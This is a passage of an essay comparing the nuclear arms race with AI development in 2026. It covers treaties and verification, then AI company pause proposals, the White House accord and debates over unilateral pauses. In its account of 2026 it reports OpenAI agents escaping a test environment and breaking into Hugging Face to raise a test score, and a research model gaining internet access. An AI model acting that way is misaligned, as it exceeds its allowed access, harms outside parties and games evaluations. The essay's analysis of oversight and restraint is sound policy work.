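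The American and Soviet plans each asked the other side to give up its protection first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secret uranium reserves and scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the proposals from being adopted.

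A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state, which is the inspection trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. The two governments also didn't share a strong fear of an arms race. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and doesn't appear to have feared either the bomb or a race. Many American officials expected to stay ahead and so weren't worried. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949. The failure of 1946 is therefore weak evidence about rivals who all understand the danger.

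Under Powell's argument about shifting power, the United States should have been tempted to attack during its monopoly years, before its advantage disappeared. Several generals and commentators did call for a preventive war, and one listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the government's restraint partly to the public's exhaustion with war and the likelihood that Soviet troops would overrun Europe. They also think overconfidence helped keep the peace, because credible information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war.

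### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission considered developing a hydrogen bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Its scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build one. In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) argued on behalf of six of the eight members present that "the extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage". The majority thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway.

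The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested a conditional pause in which all nations would be invited to pledge not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the explosion. The United States could then respond.

According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviet Union would pursue the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, and that holding back would look like weakness. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that he complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but that he seems to have had little real doubt about his decision. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York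 Review of Books.

The Joint Chiefs were probably right about Stalin, and the Soviet Union was what the numerical example calls a committed racer. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

The United States did not necessarily have to race. It tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 atomic bombs, enough to devastate the Soviet Union if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb first. The scientists and the generals agreed about how destructive the hydrogen bomb would be, but not about how much the country would lose by building it later.

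### Why the arsenals grew so large

Interests inside the American government best explain the growth of the American arsenal from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to 18,600 in 1960, when the Soviet Union had at most 1,600. Each military service wanted its own nuclear weapons. The Army acquired nuclear artillery shells, the Navy nuclear depth charges and the Air Force nuclear missiles for shooting down bombers. A prisoner's dilemma can explain why two rivals each build a deterrent, but not why one builds more than ten times as many warheads as the other.

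Politics also affected the number of missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. Satellites helped show that the United States was ahead, but the build-up continued. The Air Force wanted several thousand long-range missiles, while some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on about 1,000, partly because he doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

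In a 1967 speech, McNamara gave another reason. Missiles take years to build, so planners had prepared for the largest force the Soviet Union might have by the time new missiles were ready. He said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have built so many. Planners could use satellite images to count missiles already in the ground, but they couldn't tell from those images how many more a government would order three years later.

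Misreading the rival explains less of the later buildup. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about fivefold between 1967 and 1986, when both sides had good satellites and held regular arms talks. Neither side could have been badly wrong about how many missiles the other had, though Plous's surveys suggest that each still misjudged what the other wanted.

Fear of a disarming first strike became more reasonable in the 1970s, when missiles began to carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about half of the other side's missiles and has none left. With three warheads per missile, it needs only 667 missiles to attack all 1,000 silos and can keep 333 in reserve. Each side then has a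 reason to strike first and to fear that the other will.

Both governments could do this arithmetic, but they failed to ban the new missiles in the talks that began in 1969. The United States had already tested them and proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union hadn't tested any, so it proposed a ban on making and deploying them that still allowed tests. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers without limiting the warheads on each missile, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had run American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of the new missiles.

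A first strike would have missed most of the missile submarines at sea. In his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis argued that once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, extra weapons bring no real advantage and the competition should become pointless. On this view, leaders kept racing because they had not fully accepted what nuclear weapons had changed.

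Other scholars think the leaders knew that war would devastate both countries but doubted that this would remain true. In their 2006 article *The End of MAD?*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces in peacetime, and found a good chance that it would destroy all of them. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American officials in the 1970s used arms control to compete, because limits on missile numbers shifted the competition towards accuracy and detection, where American technology was better.

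This explains the large US spending on tracking Soviet submarines better than it explains tens of thousands of warheads. The 2006 calculation also assumed that Russia would have no useful warning, and a president who relied on it would have risked losing dozens of cities if even one submarine was missed. I think Jervis was right that neither side could sensibly expect to win a nuclear war, but the race continued because each side feared that the other might one day find a way to win.

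### What the superpowers managed to limit

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater | Fallout samples and distant sensors |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites per country | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all banned | Inspections, including monitors outside a missile factory |
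| START, 1991 | Long-range weapons, to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules | Satellites, inspections and data from missile tests |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

The early agreements covered things each side could see from outside the other's territory. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries moved their tests underground, so the treaty did little to slow the race. It did end most of the fallout, which had harmed the testing countries along with everyone else.

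The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one cause of the arms race by limiting missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Both sides knew that a nationwide defence would need huge radars that took years to build, so neither could gain much by cheating before the other noticed and responded. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

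Inspectors gained much more access after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Under the 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and neither set of promises included inspections.

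Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit arms control agreements for the fall in warheads since 1986, although the vast majority of it came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Treaties made the cuts more orderly and easier to trust, but the largest cuts came when the two countries no longer had much reason to compete. The 1991 promises are further evidence of this, since both governments mostly accepted them without a way to check.

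### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and it was failing before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main limits for one more year without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States said it would seek a new one instead (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

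The Trump administration wanted China to join. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and that it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons. The world total, about 12,187 warheads, was falling only because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones. Of these, 9,745 were available for military use, about 130 more than the previous year's estimate, though part of that increase came from a revised estimate for Russia.

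On 19 November 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps to limit their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". The leaders publicly agreed about the danger but hadn't settled how to shrink three unequal arsenals. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that they begin by freezing their forces at their current sizes.

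### How far does the comparison with AI go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because the differences show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI.

AI developers have more reason for restraint than the nuclear powers did, because a dangerous AI might escape control while its developer was still training or testing it, whereas a country could own thousands of nuclear weapons without using any. In the numerical example, building a bomb carries a very low *p*, so the nuclear race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but AI might be dangerous enough to create an assurance game. The 1963 treaty gives this idea some support, since it stopped the tests that most obviously harmed the countries conducting them. But those tests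 were also the easiest to detect, and both sides had another way to continue testing.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make restraint harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious point where extra capability matters less. A country with 300 secure warheads can tolerate a rival with 3,000, but a developer that is behind in AI might not be able to tolerate a growing gap, especially if the leader's systems could disable its defences. An essay published by the Lowy Institute argues that the United States and China are already in what Tan called the suicide region, where deterrence no longer works.

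However, the American nuclear monopoly is a reason for caution about assuming that a large lead is decisive. In 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to help him negotiate with the Soviet Union, and he turned to international control after finding that it didn't. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947 and could not have occupied the Soviet Union with them. An equally large lead in AI might be easier to turn into power, or it might also give its owner less leverage than expected.

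Private companies lead AI development, while governments paid for and controlled nuclear weapons from the start. A president who signed an arms treaty could order his own laboratories to comply. An AI treaty would have to bind companies with investors and customers, and those companies would lose money during a pause, whereas governments lost none by not building missiles. Governments could still limit AI by law, but they would be restricting a technology that people use every day and whose dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city.

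AI development is also harder to detect. Other countries would notice a hydrogen bomb test, but a training run is easy to hide. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore concentrates on development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Hatz reports Baker's conclusion that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. But chips don't give off radiation as uranium does, and once a model exists, its owner can copy it to another country without moving anything an inspector could count.

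## What happened when AI company leaders publicly agreed on the danger in 2026?

By early December 2026, the leading American AI companies had started to let in outside evaluators and had announced a few short delays, but they had not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. Their agreement about the danger was weaker than the shared knowledge in the numerical example. Several leaders wanted to slow down but not stop, and they had never agreed on how large the risk was. The year is therefore only a partial test of whether rivals who all see the danger will still race.

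### From a missing brake to a White House accord

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a global mechanism to pause AI development, according to Axios. It wanted the option to exist but did not ask anyone to pause yet. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Quartz noted that Anthropic had recently weakened its own pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, citing a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in the same week that it called for the pause mechanism.

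On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. John Schulman, who had signed to help create common knowledge, also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

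Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for having changed his mind. AI was now speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
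2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would take it too, according to ABC News. Elon Musk also responded favourably to the essay. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

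President Trump resisted new safety rules and wanted the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

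Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company can advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House also took steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents. A hotline might keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

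On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

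### Did anyone slow down at a cost?

OpenAI paused work several times. It paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

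At least two of these pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, so they are better evidence of how a company reacts to an accident than of restraint between rivals. They also didn't interrupt its existing business. On 29 September, during the longest reported stoppage of its strongest models, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products. A company that pauses training can keep selling the models it already has, and any harm to its business comes later, when its next model is late.

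Anthropic's delay is more likely to have been a real sacrifice, because no accident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

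Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would matter much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compared it with Anthropic's other new commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Adopted by Anthropic | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
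| 14-day wait for each new model | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Proposed for all companies | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the figures for waiting periods assume that developers observe those waits throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland thought the first estimate was slightly too low. The two men's judgements are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose customers while its researchers continue nearly all the other work that makes AI more capable.

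The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving towards a canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If it took six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

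By Kydd's reasoning about reassurance, rivals can learn something from a gesture only if a developer intent on winning would be unwilling to make it. A delay that sets a developer back a few days probably fails that test. Moving 100 skilled people to safety work is harder to dismiss, though some of what they learn about controlling models could also improve Anthropic's products.

Both companies did follow through on evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information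 and ask for delays.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company acting alone and a rival copying it. Amodei calls such imitation a "race to the top" and said he had often encouraged it by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had attracted them. But a company gives up far less by letting in a few evaluators than by slowing down, so OpenAI's imitation is weak evidence that it would copy a long pause.

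New models kept appearing. In July, OpenAI's newest public model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the errors OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text, a common measure of progress in pretraining, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Most of the 2026 period came before company leaders called for a slowdown in September, so the figure shows how fast pretraining was improving when they made those statements, but not whether it has slowed since.

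### Should a worried company stop alone?

In the autumn, people who agreed about the danger argued bitterly over whether a worried company should stop even if its rivals continued. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposed the view that it must, which he named SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He preferred a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he called Plan A. If nobody could arrange one, he wanted the companies that take alignment seriously to fall back on Plan C, in which they would stay ahead of the others until AI was on the brink of superintelligence, then pause together and use their lead for safety research. With a joint lead of two months, they could pause for two months, and they would release their system just before a less careful company overtook them.

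Alexander objected that stopping alone would sacrifice Plan C. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that the world needs a fallback but doubted that calls to stop would harm that fallback much. He argued that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that researchers change opinion when they resign and explain why. The September endorsements came soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, which fits his view but doesn't prove it.

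The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) described a company that stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

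In the numerical example, the option to resume greatly lowers the chance of B joining that A needs to justify stopping. At a 12% risk, if B will certainly race whenever A does, stopping for good is worthwhile for A only if there is at least a 45% chance that B will stop too. Now suppose A pauses briefly and resumes if B hasn't joined, so that a failed attempt reduces A's chance of winning only from 50% to 45%. A loses 0.09 if the attempt fails and gains 1.08 if it succeeds, so an 8% chance that B will join is enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model gave a similar result for a leader that could slow down, watch and resume.

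Irving also disputed that a company would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Such a promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which he didn't think companies tend to do. If one company has already stopped, its rivals have clearer evidence to respond to. Under his own proposal, though, the company that paused would still have to decide whether a rival's partial slowdown counted as following, while its investors and employees waited for an answer.

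Lifland proposed a similar approach to China. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C for a different reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argued that in practice it amounts to open American nationalism about AI. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to have more room to do good before the bad guys catch up. If two companies each thought they were the careful one, both would follow this plan, and neither would get to use its lead unless it was well ahead.

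Alexander replied that he, too, wanted bargains that benefit everyone. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranked a mutual pause that included governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, and accepted that those companies might fail to agree. So he and his critics disagreed less about the best outcome than about what a company should do without an agreement. In the numerical example, a short, reversible pause is the better choice even when it is unlikely to succeed, provided that it doesn't let someone else win the race. Developers with the smallest leads would find that condition hardest to meet.

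### Antitrust law and self-interest

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or hold back products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. If two AI companies agreed to delay training their next models, a court could see that as this kind of agreement, even if their motive was safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

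Both can be right, because a company breaks no antitrust law by deciding for itself to slow down or admit evaluators, while a speed limit negotiated among rivals is much more doubtful legally. The White House accord is safer because the companies agreed to discuss standards and practices, not their speed. The president's signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law, since an exemption would normally have to come from Congress. If Congress set the same limit for everyone by law, the companies wouldn't need a deal. Irving's kind of pause doesn't need one either, though publicly inviting rivals to join might still draw a prosecutor's attention.

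The same law protects the public from companies that use safety as a pretext for easing competition, and some critics saw a pretext here. Dave Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei meant what he wrote, but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The government would make every company adopt testing practices that Anthropic already had, at a time when Anthropic was ahead. Karpf added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

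Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argued that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Later agreements only partly address these doubts. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, but no law requires it to keep METR's evaluators inside the company.

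Some of Amodei's November proposals would be inconvenient for his own company, Anthropic. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both positions but pointed to a deeper problem with Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that other companies will imitate its safety practices, but this also gives them a reason to build superintelligence faster. Amodei acknowledged this tension.

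### What stood in the way

Fear of rival companies is the best-documented obstacle. Employees of several competing companies cited it in July, and Amodei compared his six-week delay with the few months that separate American developers. But no company is on record offering to stop for a fixed period if a named rival did the same, so nobody knows how the others would have answered.

The companies lacked a common rule for restraint, and the US government, the one actor that could have enforced one on all of them, did not share their concern. It had held back models over the summer, when the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By September, the administration preferred to leave safety to the companies. Trump did not want the United States to lose its edge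 over China, and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

China limits how far American companies can slow down, even if they trust one another. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, but by his own account American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the companies slowed down only until Chinese models caught up, they would gain a year at most. He wants to keep export controls partly because they could lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, in which case no plausible lead is long enough and an agreement with China is probably necessary. None of the companies that signed the accord is Chinese, and the hotline falls far short of the verified limits that such an agreement would need. China's aims are also disputed.

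Investors bought shares in Anthropic despite a warning in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later, so the sale is weak evidence of how shareholders respond to a slowdown. OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Both companies clearly have a financial reason to hurry, but there is no public case yet of investors stopping either of them from slowing down.

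As of early December, less than three months after the September endorsements, it is too early to judge their effect. Frontier models take months to train and test, so work on most of those released in the autumn probably began before the leaders spoke. Any slowdown would show up in 2027, and even then it would be hard to distinguish from one caused by shortages of chips or money.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did. They haven't, so the most informative test, whether Anthropic would follow through, hasn't happened.
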